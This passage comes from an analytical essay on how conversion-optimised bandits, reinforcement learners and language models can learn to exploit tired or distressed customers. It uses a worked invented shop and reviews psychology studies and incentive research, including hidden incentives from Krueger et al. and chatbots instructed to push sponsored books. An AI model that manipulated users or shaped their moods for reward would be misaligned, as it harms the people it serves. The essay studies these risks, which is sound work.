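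Liu, Sockin and Xiong (2023), in *Data Privacy and Algorithmic Inequality*, find a similar division for people with self-control problems, which are a lasting trait. Sharing data with platforms improves the matching of products to people, but it also exposes this group to predatory lending. The right to opt out does not fully protect them, because other people's choices to share data affect them too. In *Algorithmic Harm* (2025), Bar-Gill and Sunstein similarly argue that algorithms are likely to help consumers who are well informed and free of behavioural biases, and can seriously harm those who are not. In the shop, however, the same customer can move between these two groups within a day.

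### From the first sales to a settled policy

How quickly would a learner find the difference? A conventional experiment that shows each offer to $n$ tired visitors, tests at the usual 5% significance level and has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 5% and 9% needs

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \,(0.05 \times 0.95 + 0.09 \times 0.91)}{(0.09 - 0.05)^2} \approx 634$$

That is about 630 tired visits per offer, or about 5,100 visits of all kinds. A shop with 2,000 visits a day gets that many in two and a half days. If the only signal is the hour of the visit, the learner has to detect the difference between 5.5% and 6.5%, and the same formula gives about 8,800 late visits per offer. The small shop would need six weeks to collect them. A platform with millions of visits a day would need less than two hours at its average traffic.

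A bandit does not wait for significance. It shifts traffic as the evidence comes in, and the LinUCB rule that Target uses makes the process easy to follow. When the only feature is whether the visitor is tired, the score of an offer for tired visitors reduces to

$$\frac{s}{n+1} + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n+1}}$$

where $n$ tired visitors have seen the offer and $s$ of them have bought. Rested visitors have a separate count. Let the shop start this learner from scratch with $\alpha = 1$ and update it after every visit.

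At first the learner has no data on either offer, so it shows both about equally often. Overall conversion falls to about 5.5%, from 5.75% before. On the dashboard, the engineer sees about 110 orders a day instead of 115. Daily orders vary by ten or so through chance, so the engineer can't tell the dip from normal variation.

Within hours, 20 tired visitors have seen each offer. The plain offer has made one sale and the pressure offer three, slightly more than the 1.8 expected on average for the pressure offer. The scores are now 0.27 for the plain offer and 0.36 for the pressure offer, so the learner shows the pressure offer to roughly the next two dozen tired visitors, until its score has fallen far enough for the learner to try the plain offer again. The dashboard shows nothing unusual yet, because the difference is only two sales.

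There is also a 15% chance that the first 20 pressure offers to tired visitors sell nothing, and a learner that always repeated whichever offer had performed best might then drop the pressure offer for good. LinUCB prevents this with the second term of its score, a bonus for unfamiliar options.

By late on the second day, after about 780 visits from tired customers, the learner has shown the pressure offer in roughly 625 and the plain one in 156. At those counts the two offers have equal scores of 0.13. Meanwhile, the learner has been showing the plain offer to a growing share of rested customers. The engineer sees conversion pass 6.4% and a chart showing the pressure offer settling at about a quarter of all visits.

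After three weeks, about 10,000 tired visitors have seen the pressure offer and 400 have seen the plain one, and the learner now almost always shows tired visitors the pressure offer. Orders have risen by about 17%, to nearly 135 a day. If the dashboard breaks conversion down by offer, it shows 9% for the pressure offer and 6% for the plain one. A manager could easily conclude that the pressure offer is better, although it would sell less than the plain one if everyone saw it.

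Target's live test went through similar stages, though its model made only a harmless choice between rows of products. Rath and colleagues report that the model explored for a few days, then shifted traffic towards rows such as "Users also Viewed". Their estimate of the clicks lost to imperfect choices stopped climbing after three days. They tracked clicks, orders, additions to the cart and the bounce rate (the share of visitors who leave without going further), and took the steady bounce rate as confirmation that the model did not harm the user experience. The bounce rate would be just as reassuring in the invented shop, because a tired person who signs up for a renewing subscription has not bounced.

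Even a team that measured buyers' benefit could misread the result. During the first stage, when rested visitors also saw the pressure offer half the time, buyers' benefit was only £78 per 1,000 visits. It climbed to £270 as the learner improved, so benefit and sales rose together from the first day of the new system. The team would see the loss only by comparing the £270 with the £575 under the old policy. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) gives another reason to distrust an early rise. In its experiments with simulated agents, the training reward and the true objective improved together at first, but the true objective got worse with further training.

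### Why there is no instruction to find

An investigator searching the shop's records would find no decision to target tired people. The code contains the rule for picking the highest estimate, a list of features and a list of offers. The meeting notes record that a new feature raised orders by 17%. Somebody wrote the pressure offer, perhaps for an end-of-season sale, and is responsible for writing it, but did not decide who would see it.

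Time of day can also become a feature without anyone intending to exploit tired customers. *Episodic Contextual Bandits with Knapsacks under Conversion Models* (2025) models the chance of a conversion as a function of the customer's features and the seller's action. Where that chance changes over time, it adds the time step to the features. This is sound statistical practice, and if the selling period is a day, the learner now has the hour as an input. Target's engineers built their system so that they can add new features of users and sessions without changing the software that serves the pages. A team could therefore add the hour to a learner that lacked it in one afternoon of routine maintenance.

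The targeting rule still exists, in four estimates: 6% and 4% for rested visitors, and 5% and 9% for tired ones. By picking the larger number for each visitor, the learner behaves as if someone had written a line of code sending tired visitors to the pressure offer. It learned this rule from customers' purchases. Makhdoumi, one of the economists behind the model of glossy products, says in Duke Fuqua's *How AI Could Potentially Manipulate Consumers* that platforms can predict the forces behind impulse buying. The shop's learner increases sales through those forces without representing them.

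Sunstein and Bar-Gill (2026), replying to critics of their book, discuss whether algorithms might be said to have an unconscious. A shop this small doesn't need that idea, since anyone who knows what the column means can look up the four estimates. Larger models are harder to interpret. Strümke, Slavkovik and Stachl (2023), in *Against Algorithmic Exploitation of Human Vulnerabilities*, point out that no single behaviour marks a person as vulnerable, and that a model may build its own internal proxy for vulnerability from many behaviours at once. They argue that exploitation becomes automatic when a vulnerable condition is entangled with the quantity a system optimises. Their example is a social network that gives each user more of what holds their attention. The same procedure is harmless for someone who likes taco recipes but may worsen the condition of a depressed person who lingers on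 hopeless posts. The paper's argument is conceptual and isn't based on an experiment.

Some evidence comes from deployed systems. Carroll and colleagues think it plausible that recommenders have learned to favour angry posts and clickbait because they draw more immediate engagement. This is a one-step incentive, like the shop's. They note that companies have had to explicitly demote this material, as we would expect if the ranking had been promoting it. The inference is uncertain because people also write more of whatever spreads.

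People add to the pressure without meaning to. Carroll and colleagues observe that retraining a system and adjusting its settings is a kind of optimisation, even when each version is optimised only for the short term. If a team tries ten versions and keeps the one with the most sales, it may keep the one that has best learned to recognise tired customers, and it will record only that this version performed well.

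### When the system writes the offer

The shop's manager could stop this by deleting the pressure offer from the list of offers, but a system that generates its own text has no such list. Its possible actions are all the messages the language model can produce, so it can start using a pressure offer without anyone having written one.

The shop's figures also apply when a language model writes the messages. Suppose the model receives a description of each visit, including signs of fatigue, and the shop prompts it to write a friendly message that encourages the customer to complete the purchase. At first, 2% of messages happen to contain a deadline and a renewing subscription. Each week the shop retrains the model on the messages that led to a sale, and the retrained model writes each kind of message as often as it appeared in that training data.

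Among tired visitors, 9% buy after a message with a deadline and 5% after any other message. Such messages are therefore overrepresented in the training material, and the odds of the model writing one for a tired visitor are multiplied by $9/5 = 1.8$ each week. Deadline messages make up 3.5% of messages to tired visitors after one week, more than half after seven and more than 90% after eleven. For rested visitors the factor is $4/6$, and deadlines almost disappear. If the description contained no sign of fatigue, the factor for everyone would be $5.25/5.75$, about 0.91, and deadlines would slowly disappear. Like the bandits, the model keeps using deadlines on tired people only if it has information about their fatigue.

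The 2% of first messages that use a deadline can come from the model's original training. Carroll and colleagues note that language models learn from novels and web pages that contain plenty of manipulation, much of it too subtle to filter out. If only 0.2% of the first messages used a deadline, the tactic would still reach half of the messages to tired visitors, but in eleven weeks instead of seven. In real training, engineers often penalise a model for drifting far from its original behaviour, which would slow the growth and might stop it early. Carroll and colleagues describe a related incentive in models trained on human approval, which can win approval for a wrong answer by sounding confident.

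A company can also leave the language model unchanged, have it write a hundred versions of a message and let a bandit algorithm choose among them. This is the original shop's setup with a longer list of options, which is more likely to include one that works on tired people in particular. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* treats finer control over actions as one form of greater optimising power, and free text offers very fine control. Free text also brings the shop closer to the conditions of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, because each change of phrase can trade a little of the customer's benefit for a slightly higher chance of a sale.

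A manager can review two offers in a minute, but when every visitor gets a different message, a company may be unable to monitor them all or even recover them afterwards. Carroll and colleagues draw this last point from the legal scholar Willis's work on personalised marketing. Banning one tactic also leaves the incentive in place. If the team filters out deadlines, the weekly retraining will favour whichever remaining wording sells best to tired visitors, such as a remark that only two are left in stock.

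## The conditions the argument needs, and the evidence for each

The invented shop ended up with an exploitative policy because its figures allowed one. Real systems will tend to behave in the same way if five things are true of them:

1. Some passing states make people accept offers that they later regret.
2. The system's features carry information about those states.
3. The system has at least one action that profits from them.
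4. The reward leaves out the later regret.
5. The system has enough data, and tries enough different actions, to find the pattern.

Large platforms probably meet the conditions about features and data through their normal operations. The claim about people's emotional states is more doubtful, and psychologists have tested one version of it thoroughly.

### Does willpower run out?

According to the theory of ego depletion, self-control draws on a limited resource, so using it on one task leaves less for the next. In the usual experiment, half of the participants first do a task that takes self-control, and then everyone does a second task that also takes it. Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016), in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications*, recall that their meta-analysis of published experiments found an effect of $d = 0.62$, where $d$ is the difference between the two groups' averages in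 standard deviations. At that size, a random person from the group that did the first task would do worse on the second than a random person from the other group about 67% of the time. But another meta-analysis found signs of bias among the small studies, and its corrected estimate was close to zero.

Large replications followed. One, with 23 laboratories and 2,141 participants, found no effect. In a commentary on that project, *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, Dang (2016) objected that the replication's depleting task was too mild. In the original version, participants first got into the habit of crossing out every letter "e" and then had to resist it, but the replication skipped the habit-forming step.

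*A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (2021) reports a larger attempt, with 36 laboratories and 3,531 participants. The effect was $d = 0.06$ and not statistically significant, and the data were four times as likely under no effect as under an effect of about the expected size, $d = 0.30$. An exploratory analysis suggested a larger effect in people who reported more fatigue. Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, argue that this test does not settle the matter either way. *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2021), with 12 laboratories and 1,775 participants, found a small but statistically significant effect of $d = 0.10$.

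An effect of this size would not be enough to make the learner in the invented shop show tired visitors the pressure offer. There, the pressure offer converted 4% of rested visitors and 9% of tired ones. If visitors' inclination to accept an offer follows a bell curve and those above some threshold buy, going from 4% to 9% takes a shift of 0.41 standard deviations, about seven times the 36 laboratories' estimate of 0.06. A shift of 0.06 would raise 4% only to 4.5%. The plain offer converts 5% of tired visitors, so the learner would keep showing it to them.

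A small effect can still matter when two offers are nearly tied. If the plain offer converted 5% of all visitors and the pressure offer converted 4.9% of rested ones, a shift of 0.06 would raise the pressure offer to 5.5% among tired visitors, and the learner would switch to it for them. Each purchase could harm the buyer as much as if the pressure offer had won by a wide margin. The laboratory tasks are also short, and a long working day may have a larger effect.

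### Judges, nurses and loan officers

Decision fatigue is the related idea that people decide worse after making many decisions. The best-known evidence is a study of parole hearings in which judges released far more of the prisoners they saw in the morning or after a food break. Critics argued that the study probably overestimated the effect, and later studies of judges have had mixed results, according to *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025). The paper adds that researchers in this field have rarely committed to an analysis in advance, which makes it easy to find a pattern and attribute it to fatigue afterwards.

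The researchers' own test used calls to a Swedish telephone health service, where nurses rate how urgently each caller needs care. On weekday afternoons, calls went more or less at random to nurses who had been working since the morning or to nurses who had just started. The researchers expected the tired nurses to fall back on their usual rating more often and to choose higher urgency. Neither happened to any meaningful degree, and comparing calls before and after breaks also showed no meaningful effect. In every main test, the data were more than 22 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one.

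*Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue* (Baer and Schnall, 2021) reaches the opposite conclusion, using data on 26,501 loan applications at a large bank. Credit officers approved fewer loans around midday than early or late in the working day, which Baer and Schnall interpret as officers choosing the easier option. They did not assign applications at random, so the midday applications may have differed from the others.

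If Baer and Schnall are right, though, fatigue made the officers say no. For most shoppers too, the easy option is to buy nothing. Fatigue should therefore make people less likely to accept an ordinary offer, and should help the seller only when accepting is the easy option, as with a free trial that renews unless the customer cancels. None of this work observed shoppers, and *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* lists no studies of shopping among the 23 it covers, most of which are on healthcare and finance.

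### Sleep, mood and the weather

Experiments on sleep and gambling are small, and their results conflict. In *Framing effect, probability distortion, and gambling tendency without feedback* (Sundelin, Bayard and colleagues, 2019), 25 people were as willing to gamble after two nights of four hours in bed as after two nights of eight. In *Time of Day and Sleep Deprivation Effects on Risky Decision Making* (Ruiz-Herrera, Friedman and colleagues, 2024), 13 people stayed awake for 39 hours, and both their gains and their losses in a game of risk varied over that time. In *Sleep or Play Online Poker?*, online poker players had worse net results and played more hands when they were short of sleep.

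Time of day has a clearer association with risk-taking. *Risk taking for potential losses but not gains increases with time of day* compared the choices each of 2,599 people made in games on two different days. Later in the day, people took more risks when they stood to lose, but not when they stood to gain. The result comes from a game, but it would be useful to a betting site with customers who are behind late in the evening.

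Most evidence on mood and shopping comes from questionnaires. In *Effects of Negative Emotions and Cognitive Characteristics on Impulse Buying During COVID-19*, 716 people reported their anxiety, their depression and their tendency to buy on impulse. The correlations ranged from 0.15 to 0.29, so anxiety or depression alone accounts for at most about 8% of the variation in that tendency. These figures compare anxious people with calm people and do not show whether a person buys more on impulse when they become anxious. *The Effect of Materialism on Impulsive Buying* reports that good moods can also lead to impulse buying and that such purchases often end in regret. However, *Effect of Space Order on Impulse Buying* cites studies in which people were pleased with their impulse purchases.

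Drinking is another passing state that affects judgement. In *Alcohol Use Associated With Gambling Harm in a Population Representative Australian Sample*, people who often or always drank while gambling had 2.6 times the odds of reporting gambling harm, after adjusting for other characteristics. The study can't establish whether drinking led them to make worse bets or whether people with gambling problems also drink more.

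The best evidence I would single out in this field concerns the weather.

 

Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007), in *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, studied catalogue orders of cold-weather items. Customers were 3.95% more likely to return an item if they had ordered it on a day that was 30°F colder. The researchers attribute this to projection bias, the tendency to overestimate how much future tastes will resemble present ones, as when someone who is cold while ordering a coat overestimates how much they will want it later.

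Other purchases follow the same pattern. *Projection Bias in the Car and Housing Markets* draws on more than 40 million vehicle transactions and finds that the choice of a convertible or a four-wheel drive depends heavily on the weather on the day of purchase. Buchheim and Kolaska found that hourly advance sales of outdoor-cinema tickets vary with sunshine, although the weather at the time of purchase barely predicts the weather on the night of the film.

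The cinema study nearly separates weakened judgement from changed needs, because today's sunshine cannot make next week's film more enjoyable. In the catalogue study, customers sent the items back, which suggests regret. Together, the studies support the claim that a passing state can lead people to accept offers they later reject. But the effect on returns is small, and being cold is very different from being exhausted or distressed.

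### If the theory is wrong but the correlation is real

A conversion-optimised learner would behave no differently if ego depletion did not exist and decision fatigue were an artefact of poor studies, because it relies on correlations and not on either theory.

In the Swedish calls, for example, nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around eight in the morning and 21.1% at around midnight. Andersson and colleagues give this pattern little weight as evidence of fatigue, because different kinds of patients may call at night. A system trained to predict the ratings would still use the hour of the call, because doing so would improve its predictions.

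If the theory is wrong, the resulting policy may not count as exploitative. Late customers may accept an offer more often because they need it more, in which case the learner is serving them. They may also be a different kind of person from those who shop earlier. The University of Oxford (2021), reporting on research with bank transactions, says that people who spend more on gambling are more likely to spend at night. A betting site that finds its midnight offers unusually effective may therefore have found tired customers, or heavy gamblers who happen to be awake. In the second case, the policy responds to a lasting trait and falls outside the definition.

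The argument depends on the extra buyers regretting their purchases, which a correlation between the hour and sales cannot establish. It does not depend on ego depletion, which is one account of why people give in. The policy would still be exploitative if judgement weakened for another reason, such as drink, sleepiness or the urge to win back a loss.

### The offer must do better in the weakened state

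The condition about features needs little more support, because even weak signals of mood or fatigue were enough in the invented shop, where the time of day alone accounted for most of the harm. But a learner that can detect tired people also needs a way to act on that information.

Fatigue must change which offer sells best, not just how much people buy. If every offer sold 20% better at midnight, the best offer at noon would still be the best at midnight, and a learner that only chooses between offers would keep choosing it. In the invented shop, fatigue lowered the plain offer's conversion rate and raised the pressure offer's, so the learner switched. A system that also chooses when to send messages could exploit fatigue even if the best offer stayed the same, by sending more messages at midnight.

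The argument mostly fails for a shop with a fixed catalogue and plain terms. An example would be an online bookshop that sells every book at the publisher's price, with free returns and no subscriptions, and whose recommender decides only which books go at the top of the page. The recommender may learn that people prefer thrillers late at night, and some of them will buy a thriller they never finish. But no offer has a hidden renewal or a false deadline for a tired reader to overlook, so a lapse in judgement gives the recommender little to exploit.

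An experiment with e-books suggests that placement alone can do little to influence readers' choices, and that persuasive text can do much more. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500, using either an ordinary search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading language models. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

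When the search page listed sponsored books first, 22.4% of participants chose one. When the chatbot displayed them first but described every book neutrally, 26.8% did. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to choose sponsored books, 61.2% did. With a visible "Sponsored" label and a warning, the figure was 55.5%, which was not a statistically significant difference. The persuasive chatbots praised the sponsored books and often added caveats to their descriptions of the others. A system that writes its own text can therefore have powerful ways to influence choices, even if its catalogue is as plain as the bookshop's.

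### People who were steered and did not mind

The same experiment provides evidence against the claim that steering leads to regret. After choosing, participants could keep the book or take a dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. Salvi and colleagues conclude that people the chatbot had persuaded valued their books at least as much as those who had chosen freely. If persuasion had merely worn down their resistance, they should have been more likely to take the dollar.

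The researchers then told participants which books were sponsored and offered them the choice again. The share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion and by 1.2 points in the search group. Salvi and colleagues call these effects modest, and most people who had kept their book kept it again. But only about a third had kept it the first time, so a drop of five points is roughly one in seven of them.

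This is good evidence that a system can redirect people's choices without making them unhappy, at least when the alternatives are similar. Sponsorship was random among books that matched the participant's request, so a sponsored book was on average no worse than the others, but the invented shop's pressure offer was worse than its plain one. The dollar test is also coarse, since about two thirds of every group gave up their book for a dollar, though the books' average price was $7.40.

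We cannot tell from the experiment how people respond when tired or distressed, because the researchers did not select participants in those states or compare the same person in two conditions. Participants also reconsidered their choice within the same session, so anyone who was tired when choosing would still have been tired when reconsidering. A direct test would make the same offers to people when rested and when tired, and ask them about their choices a few days later.

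### Refunds, lost customers and reputation

There is a serious economic objection to the condition that the reward leaves out regret. Customers who regret a purchase ask for refunds, cancel, leave bad reviews and shop elsewhere. On this view, regret already reduces the company's earnings, even if nobody measures it directly, and a company that wants to survive will not keep a policy that drives its customers away.

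The invented shop shows how strong the objection can be. Per 1,000 visits, 250 come from tired people, and the pressure offer sells them 22.5 items where the plain offer would sell 12.5. If 45% of those pressure buyers return their purchase and no plain buyers do, the extra sales are gone. If nobody returns anything but half of the pressure buyers never come back, the pressure offer earns less overall than the plain one when each lost customer would have brought in future profit worth more than about nine tenths of the profit on one sale. For a grocer whose customers come every week, that future profit would be many times larger.

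But this calculation concerns the company's profit, while the learner maximises its reward. If the reward is a sale within three days, as in the email campaign for contract extensions, a refund on the tenth day does not affect it, so the learner will keep showing the pressure offer even while the company loses money. To correct this, someone must trace a customer's departure to a single offer shown one night months earlier, and then change the reward. A company can do this, and the more its customers matter to it in the long run, the more reason it has to try.

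A harder question is whether a company that does count its long-run profit would stop exploiting people.

### Why a patient platform may still mislead

Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2025), in *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation*, give reasons to doubt the objection from reputation. Their model is a fair test of the objection because the platform maximises profit over an unlimited future, and the user learns from experience and abandons bad products.

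Each product is either good, worth 1 to the user, or bad, worth 0. A user who buys a bad product eventually receives bad news about it and stops buying. If the product is glossy, the news cannot arrive until the gloss wears off, which happens at a random time. The user knows that some products are glossy but not which ones. The platform charges exactly what the user believes the product is worth, so the price rises as long as no bad news arrives.

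As an invented example, suppose that half of all products are good, and that half of the bad ones and none of the good ones are glossy. A good product is worth 1 to the user and a bad one 0, and the user will at first pay 0.50 for any product. If the platform knows no more than the user, the user breaks even on average. Suppose the platform then learns which products are glossy. A product without gloss is good with probability two thirds, so the user gains 0.17 on average by buying it. A glossy product is always bad, so the user loses 0.50. Whether the platform's knowledge helps or harms the user depends on which kind it offers more often.

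The platform prefers whichever product keeps earning. Let $\gamma$ be the rate at which bad news arrives once there is no gloss to hide it, and $\rho$ the rate at which the gloss wears off. The formula that Acemoglu and colleagues derive for the chance that a glossy product has produced no bad news by time $t$ is

$$\frac{\gamma e^{-\rho t} - \rho e^{-\gamma t}}{\gamma - \rho}$$

Suppose that bad news arrives a month after the gloss wears off, on average. If the gloss lasts a week on average, a glossy product has a 6% chance of still selling after three months, compared with 68% for a product without gloss. The platform earns more by steering the user away from glossy products, which also benefits the user. If the gloss lasts two years on average, the glossy product's chance rises to 92%. Its price meanwhile climbs from 0.50 to 0.67, because the user takes the absence of bad news as a good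 sign. The platform then has a reason to push the glossy product first. How long the gloss must last for this to pay depends on how heavily the platform discounts future profit.

More products make the problem worse because the platform is more likely to have a glossy one. With these numbers, a quarter of all products are glossy, so a platform with two products has at least one glossy product 44% of the time, and a platform with ten has one 94% of the time. The proof also requires the user to start with similar opinions of the products, so that the user will pay nearly as much for a glossy product as for any other. When the user finally discovers that a product is bad, "the platform will switch to another product", as Makhdoumi told Duke Fuqua.

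Reputation fails to protect the user because, in that last step, the user blames the product and goes on trusting the platform. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that users do not realise what the platform knows, and so learn nothing from its choice of which product to offer. They point out that the result can disappear without this assumption. If users treated any surprising offer as a sign of manipulation, the platform could not use its extra information at all.

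The reply to the objection is therefore strong for a marketplace whose customers blame individual sellers, but weaker for a shop whose customers blame the shop. In their summary for the Brookings Institution, Acemoglu and colleagues say it is unclear whether competing platforms would manipulate consumers less, and that the answer may depend on how far consumers recognise that they could be manipulated. Makhdoumi suggests that competition could even make things worse, since several platforms could each exploit the same person's data.

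A delayed cost can hide a tired customer's mistake, just as attractive presentation can hide a bad product. Someone who buys a flimsy lamp at midnight discovers the mistake when it arrives, but someone who accepts a free trial may notice nothing until the annual fee appears on a bank statement, and may not remember signing up. We should therefore expect refunds and reputation to restrain lamp sales much better than sales of subscriptions or credit. A bandit rewarded for immediate sales would promote either one, because its reward is recorded before the customer notices the mistake.

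### Too few visits to learn from

A system must also get enough visits from people in the relevant state, and must sometimes show them the offer that exploits it. A picture-framing shop with 100 visits a day, a quarter of them from tired people, would need about seven weeks to detect the large difference in the invented shop, 9% against 5%, by the usual statistical standard. A small ego-depletion effect would produce a much smaller difference, such as 5.5% against 5%. Detecting that would take about 31,000 visits from tired people per offer, or nearly seven years, and the shop will have changed its offers many times by then. With so few visits, a bandit could easily favour the wrong offer by chance.

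A platform with a million visits a day could collect the same evidence in about six hours. An effect too small for 36 laboratories to confirm may therefore be large enough for a platform to find and use. The weak psychological evidence is thus less reassuring about large companies than about small ones.

Some states are too rare for even a fairly busy shop to learn from. If one visit in 1,000 comes from someone recently bereaved, a shop with 2,000 visits a day gets two such visits, and would need 21 months to detect even the large difference. But rarity protects people only if they look different from everyone else in the data. If bereaved people browse late and scroll slowly, as tired people do, a recommender that has learned to show tired people a particular offer will show it to bereaved people too.

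## When the system learns to produce the mood it profits from

The learner in the invented shop shows the pressure offer to tired people, but it does nothing to make anyone tired, because it is rewarded only for what happens during the current visit. A long-horizon learner also counts rewards from later visits, so it can earn more reward overall by changing the condition in which a customer comes back.

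### Two visits to the shop

Reinforcement learning expresses this trade-off in the value equation. If $x$ is the visitor's state now and $a$ an action, the value of the action is

$$Q(x,a) = r(x,a) + \gamma \sum_{x'} P(x' \mid x, a)\, \max_{a'} Q(x', a')$$

The first term, $r(x,a)$, is the expected reward from this visit, which is all a bandit estimates. The second term takes the most the system can expect to earn from each state $x'$ in which the customer might return, weights it by the probability of that state, and discounts the total by $\gamma$. Because that probability, $P(x' \mid x, a)$, depends on the action $a$, what the system does today partly determines the customer's next mood.

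Suppose the shop adds a feed of product videos, and the learner can use it to keep a rested visitor scrolling late into the evening. Some of these visitors never reach the checkout, so conversion at this visit falls from 6% to 5%. They also sleep less, and the chance that they are tired at the next visit rises from 25% to 75%. At that visit the learner picks its offers as before, and 6% of rested and 9% of tired visitors buy. If it let the customer go to bed, expected conversion at the second visit is the usual 6.75%. If it kept the customer scrolling, the figure is

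$$0.25 \times 6\% + 0.75 \times 9\% = 8.25\%$$

The learner gives up one percentage point now to gain 1.5 points on the next visit. This trade is worthwhile when $1.5\gamma > 1$, meaning the next visit counts for more than two thirds as much as this one.

Over the two visits, 1,000 rested customers now make 132.5 purchases instead of 127.5. If a purchase is worth £10 to the customer under the plain offer and −£8 under the pressure offer, as before, their total benefit falls from £870 to £110, before counting the lost sleep.

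The result depends on the pressure offer. Without it, tired visitors would convert at 5% and rested ones at 6%, so the learner would make more sales by letting people rest. The result also depends on enough customers returning. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 but only 70% of customers return, the next visit counts for 0.63 as much as this one, which is just too little for the learner to gain by tiring people out.

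Over an endless series of visits, the threshold is still two thirds if a tired visitor has the usual 25% chance of being tired on the next visit. Above that threshold, the share of tired visits settles at a half instead of a quarter. Conversion rises only from 6.75% to 7%, while buyers' benefit per 1,000 visits falls from £270 to −£110.

### Finding the incentive in a diagram

Carroll and colleagues find incentives by tracing paths from a system's action to its reward, a method that comes from work on causal influence diagrams. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) sets out the mathematics. Each diagram has one node for the system's decision, one for its reward and others for things in the world, joined by arrows from cause to effect. An arrow into the decision marks information the system has when it chooses.

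Everitt and colleagues distinguish two incentives. A system has a response incentive on a variable if every optimal policy sometimes changes its decision when that variable changes. The shop's bandit has one on the visitor's present fatigue, which affects both the recorded features and the chance of a sale. A system has a control incentive on a variable if it can affect its reward by influencing that variable. The bandit has no control incentive on tomorrow's fatigue, but a long-horizon learner can have one, because scrolling tonight affects fatigue tomorrow, which in turn affects the chance of a sale tomorrow.

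They prove that a diagram allows a control incentive on a variable if and only if such a path passes through it. To establish whether the incentive exists in a particular case, one imagines that the decision $d$ changed the variable $X$ and nothing else, and asks whether the expected reward $U$ would differ:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[U_{X_d}\right] \neq \mathbb{E}\left[U\right]$$

With a discount factor of 0.5, the best policy for rested visitors is to let them go, and 100 of them bring the shop $6 + 0.5 \times 6.75 = 9.375$ discounted sales over the two visits. If the shop could get the later fatigue that scrolling causes without losing any sales tonight, the total would be $6 + 0.5 \times 8.25 = 10.125$. The two totals differ, so there is a control incentive. But keeping the customers scrolling loses the shop one sale tonight and brings $5 + 0.5 \times 8.25 = 9.125$, so the learner still lets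 them go.

The diagram alone could not have revealed that last step. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria do not measure the relative strength of incentives, and that the analyst must already know what causes what. The method is more useful for ruling out an incentive, because if the diagram has no path for it, no choice of numbers can create it.

One of their examples is close to mood. A system recommends posts, the posts influence a user's opinions, and the opinions influence clicks. A more emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, so the recommender may get more clicks by choosing posts that stir strong emotions. They derived this possibility from the diagram and did not test it on users. Some proposed remedies penalise a system for changing its users, or give it an objective that ignores this causal path.

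### How a short-sighted learner can acquire the incentive

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows that setting $\gamma$ to zero, so that the system trains only on the present visit, can fail as a safeguard. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's inputs caused by the system's own behaviour. A recommender can cause one by changing which people use the service, or by changing what the same people respond to. Such a shift can be welcome, as when a system that warns drivers of collisions makes collisions rarer.

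In their terms, an incentive is hidden if the learner behaves as though it were absent, and changing the training method can reveal it. Tired customers would bring the shop more sales, but a bandit that ignores later visits behaves as though it had no incentive to tire people out.

Krueger and colleagues built two simple "unit tests" to detect when a system reveals a hidden incentive. In one, a system repeatedly predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero. The best prediction for both is zero, but a prediction above 0.5 for one of them makes the other easier to predict next time. A system fails to the extent that it makes the worse prediction now to get the easier task later.

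The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | +½ | 0 |

Whatever the agent did last round, cooperating lowers its reward by half a point now and raises it by a full point in the next round. Keeping a customer scrolling similarly brings a loss on this visit and a larger gain on the next. An agent trained only on its present reward should defect, and in these tests ordinary short-sighted learners almost always did.

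Adding population-based training changed the results. This method trains many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner was still trained only on immediate reward, yet with large populations and short intervals between replacements, they often ended up cooperating. A learner that happens to cooperate for several rounds benefits later from its own earlier moves. Its own training ignores those later rewards, but the selection step counts them, so the learner is more likely to be copied.

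Krueger and colleagues also revealed the incentive without selection, using Q-learning, which estimates the value equation from experience, with $\gamma = 0$. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent ended up cooperating most of the time. Because it usually repeated its last move, it mostly compared cooperating after cooperation, which gives a reward of 0, with defecting after defection, which gives −½. It thus credited the present move with the effect of the previous one. These failures occurred only from a particular starting point. Otherwise, the agent always learned to defect.

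A team that tries ten versions of a bandit and keeps the one that sells the most is selecting in the same way. Suppose each version serves its own group of customers for several months, and one has a setting, perhaps autoplaying videos, that happens to keep rested visitors up late. Its conversion rate settles at 7% while the others stay at 6.75%, so the team keeps it. By the earlier formula, reliably detecting this difference takes about 160,000 visits per version, which only a large platform is likely to have.

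The result also requires customers to stay with the same version of the bandit. If each customer met a different version at every visit, another version would collect the extra sales. Krueger and colleagues used this idea as a countermeasure. They rotated learners among copies of the environment, which reduced cooperation to near the level of ordinary learners in most settings.

It did not help in their simulation of news recommendation, which had ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing an article always raised the reader's interest in that topic, and readers used the service more when they liked what they saw. Population-based training predicted clicks more accurately and changed readers' interests faster and by more. After a few hundred steps, one type of reader usually dominated the audience. The extra drift in interests appeared only in learners more than 60% accurate, which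 suggests that a weak system may not respond to an incentive that a stronger one does. The researchers built the drift into the simulation, so the experiment shows only that the training method can increase it.

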